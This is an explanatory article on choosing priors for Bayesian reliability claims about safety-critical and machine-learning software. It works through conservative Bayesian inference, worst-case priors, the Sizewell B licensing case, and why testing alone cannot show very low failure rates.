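# Choosing a prior that does not make reliability claims for autonomous and machine-learning systems optimistic

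## Why the prior matters when testing shows few or no failures

Software is safety-critical if its failure can kill people or do great damage. Examples include the program that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a reading leaves its safe range, the flight controls of an airliner and the braking system of a self-driving car. Before such a system enters service, an assessor has to judge whether it will fail rarely enough. One important kind of evidence is operational testing, in which engineers run the software for a long time under realistic conditions and count the failures.

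Good safety-critical software seldom fails in testing, so the assessor usually has a long test record with at most one or two failures. Bayesian inference combines this record with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believed about the software's failure probability before the tests. The result is the *posterior*, an updated distribution that gives the probability that the software is reliable enough. If the record held hundreds of failures, assessors with quite different priors would reach similar posteriors. With no failures, their posteriors may differ widely, and an assessor can get a reassuring answer largely by choosing a convenient prior. Researchers at the Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's, University of London, have developed a remedy called conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states only the few probabilities that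 the evidence justifies, then computes the least favourable posterior that those statements permit.

### What the failure probability measures

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) attributes the randomness in software failures to the program's inputs. A program does not wear out, and it is either right or wrong on any given input, but the inputs it receives are unpredictable. The possible inputs on which it goes wrong form its failure region, and the failure probability X is the chance that the next input falls in that region.

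That chance depends as much on the operational profile (how often each kind of input occurs in use) as on the code, so X can change even if the program stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

The unit of counting depends on the system. Reactor protection software acts only when something has gone wrong in the plant. Each such occasion is a demand, so X is the probability of failure on demand (pfd). For a self-driving car, X may be the probability of a fatal accident in one mile (pfm), and for a component that classifies what the car's sensors detect, the probability that one classification is wrong (pfc).

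The simplest model of testing treats tests as tosses of a biased coin. Each test fails with the same probability X, independently of the others. This is called a Bernoulli process, and its tests are said to be i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed". Under this model the chance of k failures in n tests is proportional to Xᵏ(1 − X)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the chance of no failures is (1 − X)ⁿ. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that the model is usually justified on the grounds that demands on the software are rare and that the software and its surroundings return to a fresh state between them. They also stress that the model is an assumption, since the inputs that cause failures may arrive in clusters. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational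 Testing*, apply the same model to cars, with a mile in place of a demand, and defend it as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases.

### Bayes' rule and two kinds of confidence

Suppose the claim is that X is at most some bound p. After k failures in n tests, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of the claim as a ratio:

P(X ≤ p | k failures in n tests) = ∫₀ᵖ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x) ÷ ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x)

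F is the prior. The second integral multiplies the prior weight at each possible failure probability x by the likelihood of this test record at x, and adds up the products. The first integral does the same, but only for acceptable values, which are those up to p. The posterior probability is therefore the share of the total that comes from acceptable values. If that share reaches the required confidence c, often 95%, the assessor can make the claim.

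Classical statistics also uses the word "confidence", but with a different meaning. As Zhao and colleagues explain, 95% classical confidence in the bound p means that if X were above p, a failure-free record of this length would have had at most a 5% chance. This describes how severe the test was and needs no prior, but it doesn't give the probability that this particular program is good enough. Comparing the two kinds of confidence is reasonable because engineers use both to make the same decisions. But anyone who reads a classical 95% as a 95% probability that the claim is true has implicitly adopted a prior.

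### A thousand demands without a failure

In this example, protection software has handled 1,000 demands without failing, and the claim is that X is at most 0.001. The table gives the results for three priors. The uniform prior treats every value of X between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and near 1. The two-point prior puts 90% of its weight at 0.0001 and the other 10% just above 0.001.

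| Prior | Probability that X ≤ 0.001 before testing | After 1,000 demands, no failures | After 1,000 demands, one failure | Failure-free demands needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 63% | 26% | about 2,990 |
| Jeffreys | 2% | 84% | 43% | about 1,920 |
| Two-point | 90% | 96% | 69% | about 830 |

The two-point figure is easy to check by hand. Software with X = 0.0001 survives a thousand demands with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.905, and software with X = 0.001 survives with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.368. Multiplying these by their prior probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 0.814 and 0.037. The posterior probability that X = 0.0001 is 0.814 divided by the sum, or 96%. If the prior instead puts only 10% on 0.0001 and 90% on 0.001, the same thousand successes give a posterior probability of 21% that X = 0.0001.

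After 1,000 tests without a failure, the classical confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.001 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A uniform prior gives a posterior probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰¹, which is equivalent to one extra test. Someone who misreads the classical confidence as the probability that the bound holds is therefore adopting approximately a uniform prior. That prior is a strange one for protection software, because someone who holds it would expect the software to fail on half of all demands before seeing any tests.

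The test record cannot show which of these answers is right. A thousand successes are only about two and a half times as likely when X is 0.0001 as when it is 0.001, so they move the two-point prior only from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 22 to 1. The uniform prior moves much further, from 0.1% to 63%, because nearly all the bad software it allows for fails far more often than the target permits, and a thousand successes nearly rule out software that bad. They are only weak evidence against software that narrowly misses the target. To choose between the priors, the assessor needs a much longer test or other evidence, about how the developers built and checked the program or how similar programs have behaved.

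An assessor who claims ignorance still has to choose a prior. Littlewood and Strigini tried the standard method for constructing a prior that carries as little information as possible. When the test showed no failures, the resulting posterior was not a proper probability distribution, and they could predict nothing from it. They had to pick a different "ignorant" prior, which they called rather unrealistic.

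### Two meanings of "optimistic"

A reliability claim can be optimistic because it is stronger than the assessor's own beliefs and evidence support. Suppose an assessor has good grounds for 90% confidence that X is at most 0.0001, but no grounds for saying anything about the remaining 10%. The two-point prior above is the worst case consistent with that belief, since no prior with 90% of its weight at or below 0.0001 gives less than 96% confidence after the thousand successes. If the assessor instead spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all the values from 0.0001 up to 1, which may seem harmless, posterior confidence rises above 99.99%. The remaining doubt has shrunk almost a thousandfold, and no test or analysis accounts for the change. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, objects for this reason to the common advice to use standard mathematical functions,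 saying that engineers who follow it "pretend they know more than they do".

A claim can also be optimistic in the simpler sense that the system is worse than claimed. Suppose X is actually 0.002. The software still has about a 14% chance of completing a thousand demands without failing. If it does, the assessor will have 96% confidence in a false claim, even though the arithmetic is correct. A worst-case prior takes the assessor's 90% as given, so if that figure is based on a careless verification report, the error carries over to the posterior. This is why Salako and Muhammad (2025) remark, in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, that the conservatism of CBI is relative, not absolute. Whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the beliefs that the assessor can justify, the statistical model and the claim.

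A prior for X cannot correct for a bad model of failures or a poor record of them. Salako and Zhao find that the i.i.d. assumption can make assessments extremely optimistic, because software whose failures cluster may be very likely to pass a long test despite a high X. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that records that omit the type of each failure can similarly make assessments optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A careful choice of prior stops assessors from claiming more than they believe, but it cannot by itself ensure that their beliefs are true.

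Small doubts of this kind can dominate the risk. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger who boards a new model knowing nothing more about it faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³. That is ten thousand times the certified figure, and almost all of it comes from the 10% of models that are far less safe than certified.

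### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

For a bound of 0.001, a fairly modest amount of testing resolves the disagreement among the three priors in the table. After 10,000 failure-free demands, each gives a probability of more than 99.9% that the bound is met. As a rough rule, ordinary priors stop mattering once the number of failure-free tests is several times 1/p, where p is the bound. But many safety requirements set p so low that nobody can run that many tests. The best-known requirement, for civil transport aircraft, is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour.

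Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who starts with almost no prior belief about a program's reliability, and sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. For this observer to give the program an even chance of running for 10⁹ hours without failing, it must first pass 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

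They also asked what prior belief an assessor would need for a short test to be enough. In their example, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand. One prior that just suffices already gives a 46% chance, before any testing, that the software will survive a million hours, and the test raises this to 50%. The other priors they tried start even closer to 50%, so an assessor who believes in a million-hour system after a thousand-hour test must have more or less believed in it beforehand.

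Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by classical methods. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. One copy of the system would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. They noted that such systems are so expensive that budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

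Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not make the required testing time practical. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli's fitted curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The exception they found is software that receives one input a month in service but that testers can run at a tenth of a second per input, which needs only 16 days of testing. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second in service, so testing it at that rate saves no time.

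Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that an assessor can only show a bound together with a level of confidence in it, and that the feasible pairs differ from system to system. They stood by the basic message of the 1993 papers, but rejected some readers' view that those papers set a fixed limit on credible claims, often a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Faster computers now make very long simulated tests practical. The doubt is then whether anyone can trust the simulation and the procedure that decides if each output was correct.

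### What machine learning changes

If testing cannot justify an extreme reliability claim, most of the support has to come from the prior. The prior must in turn be based on evidence such as a simple design, mathematical proofs about the code, or the record of earlier products from the same team. Littlewood and Strigini found this evidence weak even for conventional software. By their formula, if a development method has succeeded in all ten projects so far and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success in the eleventh is only 11 in 12.

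Engineers have less design evidence for a machine-learned component because it takes its behaviour from training data and has no step-by-step design to check. Traditional assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report as infeasible for AI and machine learning. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that assurances about generative AI's results can only be probabilistic because its foundation is statistical rather than formal. Zhao and colleagues conclude that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important.

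This result is a problem because evidence from operation is the first to run short. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, and a car maker relying on road tests alone would need hundreds of millions of miles without a death to show that its cars do as well. Zhao and colleagues see a partial solution in the vehicle's design. Many self-driving cars have a separate safety subsystem with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. If it works without machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional means and gain some justified confidence before the car reaches a public road. Strigini cautions that such a subsystem is less likely to be free of dangerous faults in a more complex environment, and that the safety it adds depends on which hazardous situations the main driving system gets into.

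## An expert who can state only one confidence bound

Even for conventional software, design evidence rarely supports a whole prior distribution. An expert who has studied the design, the analysis of the code and the developers' record may be able to defend only one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001". *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out what an assessor can safely conclude from one such statement and a failure-free test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) credits Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues with introducing the idea of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI).

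### The licensing of Sizewell B

The problem arose in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The reactor has a software-based primary protection system and a simpler secondary one built in hardware. The software was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻⁴, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the plant's whole safety case (the documented argument that it is safe enough) then showed that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the software on that basis. Extensive testing after licensing supported the 10⁻³ figure with high confidence.

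Bishop and colleagues recall that the reasoning at one stage seemed to run roughly as follows. We are reasonably confident that the software is better than 10⁻⁴. To be safe, we will claim only 10⁻³, which is so cautious that we can treat it as the true value in the calculations for the rest of the plant.

This is attractive in practice because a plant's safety case combines figures for many components. Carrying a probability distribution for each through the arithmetic is difficult or impossible, while a single number known to be pessimistic is easy to use. But it was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure and how they had treated the remaining doubt. If "sufficiently confident" means 99%, they still have to account for the other 1%.

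### Beliefs that come with a convenient distribution

In symbols, the expert's statement is P(X ≤ ε) = θ. The bound ε is typically the failure probability the developers aimed for, and θ is the expert's confidence that they achieved it. This is a partial prior because infinitely many full distributions satisfy it, and the expert has given no reason to prefer one to another.

Assessors usually pick a prior distribution anyway. Suppose the expert is 90% confident that X is at most 0.0001 (θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001), and the assessor chooses from the Beta family, the standard set of distributions for an unknown probability. The Beta distribution with parameters 1 and about 23,000 fits the expert's statement exactly, but it also makes the probability that X exceeds 0.001 about one in ten billion. The expert did not say how far X might exceed 0.0001, so that tiny probability comes only from the assessor's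 choice of distribution.

Bishop and colleagues note that it is hard to elicit even one or two points of an expert's distribution, and a full distribution has infinitely many. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) therefore leaves the rest of the prior unspecified and finds the least favourable result consistent with the bound the expert stated.

### The worst case before any testing

A prior is least favourable only with respect to a particular quantity. Bishop and colleagues chose the expected value of X, which is also the expert's probability that the software will fail on the next demand. This probability combines uncertainty about which demand will arrive with uncertainty about how good the software is, and an engineer might use it in the calculation for the whole plant.

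Before testing, the worst prior is easy to find. The expert has placed probability θ somewhere between 0 and ε, and 1 − θ somewhere above ε. The expected value is largest when each portion sits as far to the right as it can, so θ goes to ε itself and 1 − θ goes to 1, where the software fails on every demand. The expected failure probability can therefore be as high as

θε + (1 − θ)

With θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.0001 this is 0.10009. Almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt, so tightening ε would make no practical difference. To reduce the worst case to 0.001 by belief alone, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that X is below 0.0001. Bishop and colleagues call this result disappointing and unlikely to be of practical interest. It also refutes the simplest form of the informal argument, because an expert who is 99% confident that X is below 10⁻⁵ may still face an expected failure probability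 of 0.01, ten times the 10⁻³ that seemed cautious.

### The worst case after a failure-free test

A single success rules out X = 1, so the prior just described is no longer the worst. After n failure-free demands, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight at each value x by (1 − x)ⁿ, the chance of passing all n demands. Moving some prior weight to a higher x now raises the failure probability that weight contributes but reduces its share of the posterior.

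Moving the weight at or below ε up to ε raises its value and leaves less posterior weight on the good end of the scale. Both effects make the result worse, so the worst place for θ is still ε.

For the weight above ε, the effects conflict, and the worst place is a compromise between them. A single point is enough to produce the worst case. The expected failure probability after n successes equals 1 minus a ratio, the chance of surviving n + 1 demands divided by the chance of surviving n. If doubt spread out above ε is moved to the one point that gives the same chance of surviving n + 1 demands, the chance of surviving n demands does not fall. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions. The ratio therefore does not rise, so the expected failure probability is at least as high as it was when the doubt was spread out.

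With the doubt at a point q, the expected failure probability after the test is

E = [θ·ε(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)·q(1 − q)ⁿ] ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

and the worst q is the one that makes E largest. The table tries several values for θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and a test of 4,602 demands, the length that gives 99% classical confidence that X is below 0.001.

| Where the doubtful 10% sits (q) | Chance of surviving the test there | Posterior weight on q | Expected failure probability |
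|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (equal to ε) | 63% | 10% | 0.0001000 |
| 0.0002 | 40% | 6.6% | 0.0001066 |
| 0.000326 | 22% | 3.8% | 0.0001085 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.0001016 |
| 0.01 | about 10⁻²⁰ | practically 0 | 0.0001000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001000 |

If q is 1, the software could not have passed the test, so passing removes the doubt. If q equals ε, some doubt remains, but it does not raise the mean because the doubtful software is as good as the rest. The mean E is largest between these values, at a q of about 0.000326. Setting the derivative of E to zero gives q = (1 + nE) ÷ (n + 1), which places the worst q about 1/n above the worst-case mean. Software that fails about once in n demands has a fair chance of passing a test of length n, and it fails often enough to raise the mean noticeably if it does pass.

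The test therefore lowers the worst-case mean from about 0.1 to about 0.00011. The excess over ε is never more than (1 − θ) ÷ (2.718·θ·n), so doubling the length of the test halves this limit. The convenient Beta prior gives an expected failure probability of 0.000043 before the test and 0.000036 after it. Because the expert says nothing about the remaining 10%, the worst-case mean is more than 2,000 times the Beta figure before testing, but only about three times the Beta figure after 4,602 successes.

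### What the published figures show

Bishop and colleagues used a weaker bound, ε = 0.0005, and three levels of confidence in it. Their worst-case expected failure probabilities, rounded to two significant figures, fall quickly.

| Failure-free demands | θ = 0.90 | θ = 0.95 | θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
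| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

The first few successes reduce the worst-case expected value the most because they rule out software that fails nearly always, the possibility that dominated that value before testing. The informal argument from Sizewell B is therefore much stronger once there is some evidence. An expert with 99% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁵ needs only four failure-free demands to bring the worst-case expected value below 10⁻³.

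This number is the chance of failure on the next demand, averaged over the expert's uncertainty about X. It does not guarantee that X itself is below 10⁻³, and four successes would hardly change the expert's confidence that it is. The calculation assumes that the test demands represent real use and that the procedure for checking outputs catches every failure.

The figures level off at 0.0005 further down the columns. However long the software runs without failing, the worst-case mean never drops below ε, because the worst prior puts no probability below ε. An assessor who needs to claim 0.0001 for the plant's safety case cannot support that claim with a belief about 0.0005, even after a million successes. Bishop and colleagues consider this too conservative, since most experts who had watched a very long failure-free run would come to believe that the failure probability was much smaller.

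One remedy is to ask the expert for a second confidence level, at a bound below the figure the plant needs. The authors doubt that this would work well, because the expert would have to estimate a very small probability, and people are known to be poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution.

They prefer to ask how likely it is that the software is fault-free, so that X is exactly zero. An expert can support such a belief by pointing out that the software's function and design are simple and that parts of it have been formally verified. Suppose the expert has 90% confidence in the bound of 0.0005, and 50 of those percentage points are confidence that the software is fault-free. After 1,000 successes, the worst-case mean is then 0.000186, compared with 0.000539 if none of those points are. If all 90 are, the worst-case mean is 0.000039.

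Salako and Muhammad show that if the assessor has stated only one bound and the test contains even one failure, the guaranteed chance of surviving any future demands is zero, however many successes there are. The statement "X is at most ε" permits a prior that puts all of the probability θ at X = 0, which one failure rules out. That leaves the other 1 − θ, where nothing limits how large X can be. To avoid this, the assessor also needs grounds for thinking that X is above some small positive value.

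### A different worst case for each claim

Bishop and colleagues warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different claim, and the example above shows why. The worst prior for the expected value after 4,602 demands puts the doubtful 10% at 0.000326. An assessor who reused it to judge the claim that X is at most 0.001 would be certain of the claim before any testing, because both of the prior's points lie below 0.001. The worst prior for confidence in a bound puts the doubtful 10% just above that bound.

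The paper's treatment of fault-free software has this problem. It calculates the posterior probability that the software is fault-free from the prior that is worst for the expected value, and calls the result conservative. For an expert who is 99% confident in a bound of 0.0005 and gives the software a 50% chance of being fault-free, this probability is 62% after 1,000 successes and approaches certainty as the test grows longer.

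Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, later found the worst prior for this question. It assigns good but imperfect software failure probabilities so close to zero that no test can tell it apart from fault-free software. By their formula, the same beliefs and 1,000 successes guarantee only 50.2%, and no test, however long, guarantees more than 50.5%.

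The chance of surviving m future demands also needs its own calculation. Bishop and colleagues reject the shortcut of calculating it as (1 − E)ᵐ, where E is the worst-case mean. The shortcut is safe, because averaging over an uncertain X can only raise the chance of survival, but it is more pessimistic than the beliefs require. In the running example, it gives a 33.8% chance of surviving 10,000 further demands, while the least favourable prior gives 35.2%.

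When a plant relies on two systems that must both fail before anything goes wrong, multiplying their estimated probabilities of failure can give too small a result, even if each estimate is pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues point out that a demand on which one system fails may well be a difficult one, which makes failure of the other more likely.

### The objection that nobody believes a two-point prior

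No sensible engineer thinks that X must be either 0.0001 or 0.000326. Zhao and colleagues take this objection seriously. They argue that it may be reasonable to give even odds that a program is perfect, but that it would generally be unreasonable to give a 20% chance that its failure probability is exactly 0.1234. If every assessor would immediately reject the worst-case prior, its result may be more pessimistic than any assessor's actual beliefs would give.

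Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints, here the 90% and the 0.0001, rather than the worst-case prior itself. The prior's two points only show how unfavourable a result those constraints allow. They add that as the assessor states more of the prior, the conservative result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. The gap between the two results therefore measures how much of the prior the assessor has not stated.

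Banning point masses would change the result very little. A smooth distribution with two narrow peaks near 0.0001 and 0.000326 gives almost the same result as the two points, and the difference disappears as the peaks narrow. To gain anything, the assessor has to rule out whole shapes of distribution.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of restricting the prior's shape for an assessor who gives a 50% chance that the software is fault-free and a 1% chance that X exceeds 0.001. With no restriction on shape, 10,000 successes guarantee a 50.5% probability that the software is fault-free. The figure stayed at 50.5% when they restricted the non-zero part of the prior to the Beta family, because that family includes U-shaped curves, which concentrate probability at both ends. When they also excluded the U-shaped curves, the figure rose to 78% after 10,000 successes and 96% after 100,000.

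They insist that the assessor must make such exclusions before seeing the test results, since changing a prior because its consequences are embarrassing would defeat the purpose. They also concede that a regulator might refuse to accept the Beta family. An assessor who believes that the distribution has a single peak has good reason to state and defend that belief, and will get a less pessimistic answer by doing so, but assuming a single peak for convenience again risks making the reliability claim optimistic.

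The objection reflects a disagreement about what assessors have in their minds. If an expert has a complete distribution in mind but struggles to describe it, a smooth curve may approximate it fairly, and the two-point prior may oversimplify it badly. Zhao and colleagues lean towards the view that the expert has no such distribution "in his head", only a few limited beliefs, in which case the smooth curve has nothing to approximate.

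### Robust Bayesian analysis and imprecise probability

Statisticians worked with sets of priors long before engineers applied them to software. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs, of which the prior is the most distrusted. Lavine's *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (1987) quotes Berger's earlier statement that an answer is good only if it would be approximately the same for any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data.

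One way to check this is to vary the prior and record how much the answer changes. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the range of posterior probabilities produced by mixing a chosen prior with a small share of some other distribution. (Their ε is the size of that share, not an engineering target.) A partial prior like those used in CBI defines a different set of distributions, but the question is still how much the posterior probability varies across the set.

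Imprecise probability, a theory associated mainly with the statistician Peter Walley, goes further by treating the set of distributions as a proper description of what someone believes, with a lower and an upper probability for each event. Even the 90% could then become an interval, say 85% to 95%. Salako and Muhammad suggest this as a possible extension of CBI.

In the running example, the statement "90% confident that X is at most 0.0001" allows an expected failure probability anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.10009 before testing. A robust Bayesian would report the whole range and conclude that the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. After 4,602 successes, the range is 0 to 0.00011. The lower end is 0 because the expert's statement permits a prior in which the software either never fails or always fails, and a single success rules out the second possibility.

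CBI reports only the upper end, because an assessor who must accept or reject the software wants to know whether the worst permitted case is still acceptable. Salako and Muhammad describe this as a special case of maximin decision-making, which judges each action by its worst outcome. The upper end is usually the figure that matters for a licensing decision. But a bad figure alone doesn't show whether the software is poor or the expert has merely said very little. If the full range is as wide after testing as it was before, the second explanation is clearly possible.

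## Protection software tested with a uniform prior and with worst-case priors

An assessor who cannot justify a confidence bound often uses a standard prior, such as the uniform or Jeffreys prior, which requires no statement about the particular software. After k failures in n demands, the expected value of X is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) under the uniform prior and (k + ½) ÷ (n + 1) under the Jeffreys prior. Both estimates are positive even when k is zero, whereas the ratio k ÷ n would imply that the software never fails.

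### Standard priors in the nuclear industry

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes failure probabilities for reactor protection hardware that match the Jeffreys formula, which adds half a failure and one demand to the observed counts. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) lists one failure in 97,359 demands for a reactor trip breaker and gives a failure probability of 1.54 × 10⁻⁵, which is 1.5 ÷ 97,360. Dividing the observed failures by the demands gives an estimate a third lower. For a component with 55 failures in about 100,000 demands, the added half-failure raises the estimate by only 1%.

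The NRC document warns that software has no failure rate in the sense that hardware does. It also describes a dispute between engineers, who generally hold that nobody can quantify the probability of a design error, and risk analysts, who estimate it from data, models and expert judgement. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) side with the analysts in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*. They argue that a test under realistic conditions can measure how often a defect causes a failure, because the conditions that trigger it arrive at random.

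They tried this on a digital system that controls and protects an experimental loop in a test reactor in Idaho. They took accident scenarios from the reactor's risk model, simulated the resulting temperatures, pressures and flows, and fed the system 10,000 different test cases. They attributed no failures to the system. One apparent failure in an early run did not recur in 100 repeats, and they blamed the test equipment. This judgement matters because, under the Jeffreys prior, 10,000 demands without a failure give an expected X of 0.00005, and a single failure would triple that figure.

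Assessors have had little help with these choices. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Littlewood and Ladkin (2015) found a lack of practical guidance on evaluating critical software statistically. They took up the subject after a client asked about the advisory material in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

### Why a uniform prior is not ignorance

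The uniform prior is often called an "ignorance" prior. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, also use the name, but they point out that someone who is indifferent between all values of one quantity cannot also be indifferent between all values of another quantity calculated from it.

Suppose a protection system will face 1,000 demands in its life. One assessor claims to know nothing about X, the probability that the system fails on a demand, and gives X a uniform prior. Under this prior, the probability that the system has at least an even chance of surviving all 1,000 demands is 0.07%. A second assessor claims to know nothing about the chance of surviving all 1,000 demands and gives that chance a uniform prior, which raises the probability to 50%. The first assessor would reach the second's prior after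 seeing 999 demands without a failure, but neither has run a test.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a rule that avoids this inconsistency by giving the same prior whichever quantity the assessor starts from. The resulting prior still represents a definite belief and, like the uniform prior, implies that the software should be expected to fail on half of all demands, which is strange. Taken literally, the uniform prior also implies 99.99% confidence that X is above 0.0001, and an assessor who believed that would have no reason to test the software.

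Littlewood and Wright use the uniform prior for illustration, and recommend that anyone with real knowledge of the software express that knowledge in a prior instead. They prove that, for a bound on X, the uniform prior and the classical method differ by one test however many failures the record contains. They see this as the uniform prior's one merit, because it lets a classical statistician accept the results without believing in the prior.

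### What a failure should cost

Their paper grew out of a real case in which a company that ran a nuclear reactor offered to show by testing that its software-based protection system met its target, a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand. The plan called for 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% classical confidence in that target.

Everyone agreed that engineers would have to find and remove the fault behind any failure, because no regulator would license a system with a known fault. They also had to decide how long the next test should be. The proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and run the original test again from the beginning. This looked cautious because it gave the software no credit for its successes before the failure.

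Littlewood and Wright object that restarting the count also discards the evidence from the failure. A failure early in the test is a sign of poor software, perhaps from a weak development process or an overcomplicated design. If engineers kept restarting the test without fixing anything, even bad software would eventually pass.

They propose keeping one running record of all demands and failures and applying Bayes' rule to the whole record. The length of the next test then depends on how the requirement is worded. The table compares two requirements that, starting from a uniform prior, both take 4,602 failure-free demands to meet.

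| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that X is below 0.001 | Total demands for a 99.01% chance of surviving the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the requirement for a bound on X, if the first demand fails, 6,634 more must succeed, so restarting the count and requiring 4,602 successes is far too lenient. If demand 2,033 fails, the restart requires exactly the right number. If demand 4,602 fails, only 2,033 more successes are needed, so the restart is stricter than necessary.

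The requirement about future demands is always harder to meet after a failure. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the next test must be 4,627 demands long. The chance of surviving a few dozen demands depends almost entirely on the expected value of X, which under the uniform prior is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). One failure doubles the numerator, so the total number of demands must double too.

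Littlewood and Wright prefer this requirement for safety-critical systems because a regulator wants to know how the system will perform, and confidence in a bound does not account for the remaining doubt. They also like that a failed test always counts against the system.

Both rules assume that the repair does not change the software's reliability. Littlewood and Wright defend this assumption because the known faults in software differ in their effects by several orders of magnitude, so removing one may barely improve reliability. They concede that the assumption is not pessimistic enough, because a botched repair could introduce a new and much worse fault. Their model leaves out this possibility, which was the original reason for treating repaired software as new.

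### Keeping only part of the uniform prior

Salako and Muhammad ask how much of the result for the uniform prior depends on its shape. They divide the possible values of X into intervals and keep only the probability that the uniform prior gives to each interval:

- a probability of 0.000001 that X is at most 0.000001;
- a probability of 0.000099 that X is between 0.000001 and 0.0001;
- a probability of 0.9999 that X is above 0.0001.

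The least favourable prior is now the one that satisfies these three statements and gives the software the smallest chance of handling m more demands without failure, after k failures in n demands. Salako and Muhammad show how to find it for any number of intervals and any probabilities.

Their first step makes the search manageable. For any prior that satisfies the statements, there is a prior with a single point in each interval that gives the same chance of survival. If wᵢ is the probability of interval i and xᵢ is a point in it, the problem is to choose the points so as to minimise

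[Σ wᵢ xᵢᵏ(1 − xᵢ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [Σ wᵢ xᵢᵏ(1 − xᵢ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

The denominator is the chance of the observed record, and the numerator is the chance of that record followed by m successes.

With no failures, one value of X, here called q, determines where every point goes. The interval that contains q has its point at q, and every other interval has its point at whichever end is nearer to q. As in the earlier worst case for the expected value, q is a compromise between passing the test and failing afterwards. If R is the smallest possible chance of survival, then

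R = (1 − q)ᵐ × (n + m) ÷ n

R must also equal the ratio above when the points are in these positions. Only one pair of values for q and R satisfies both conditions.

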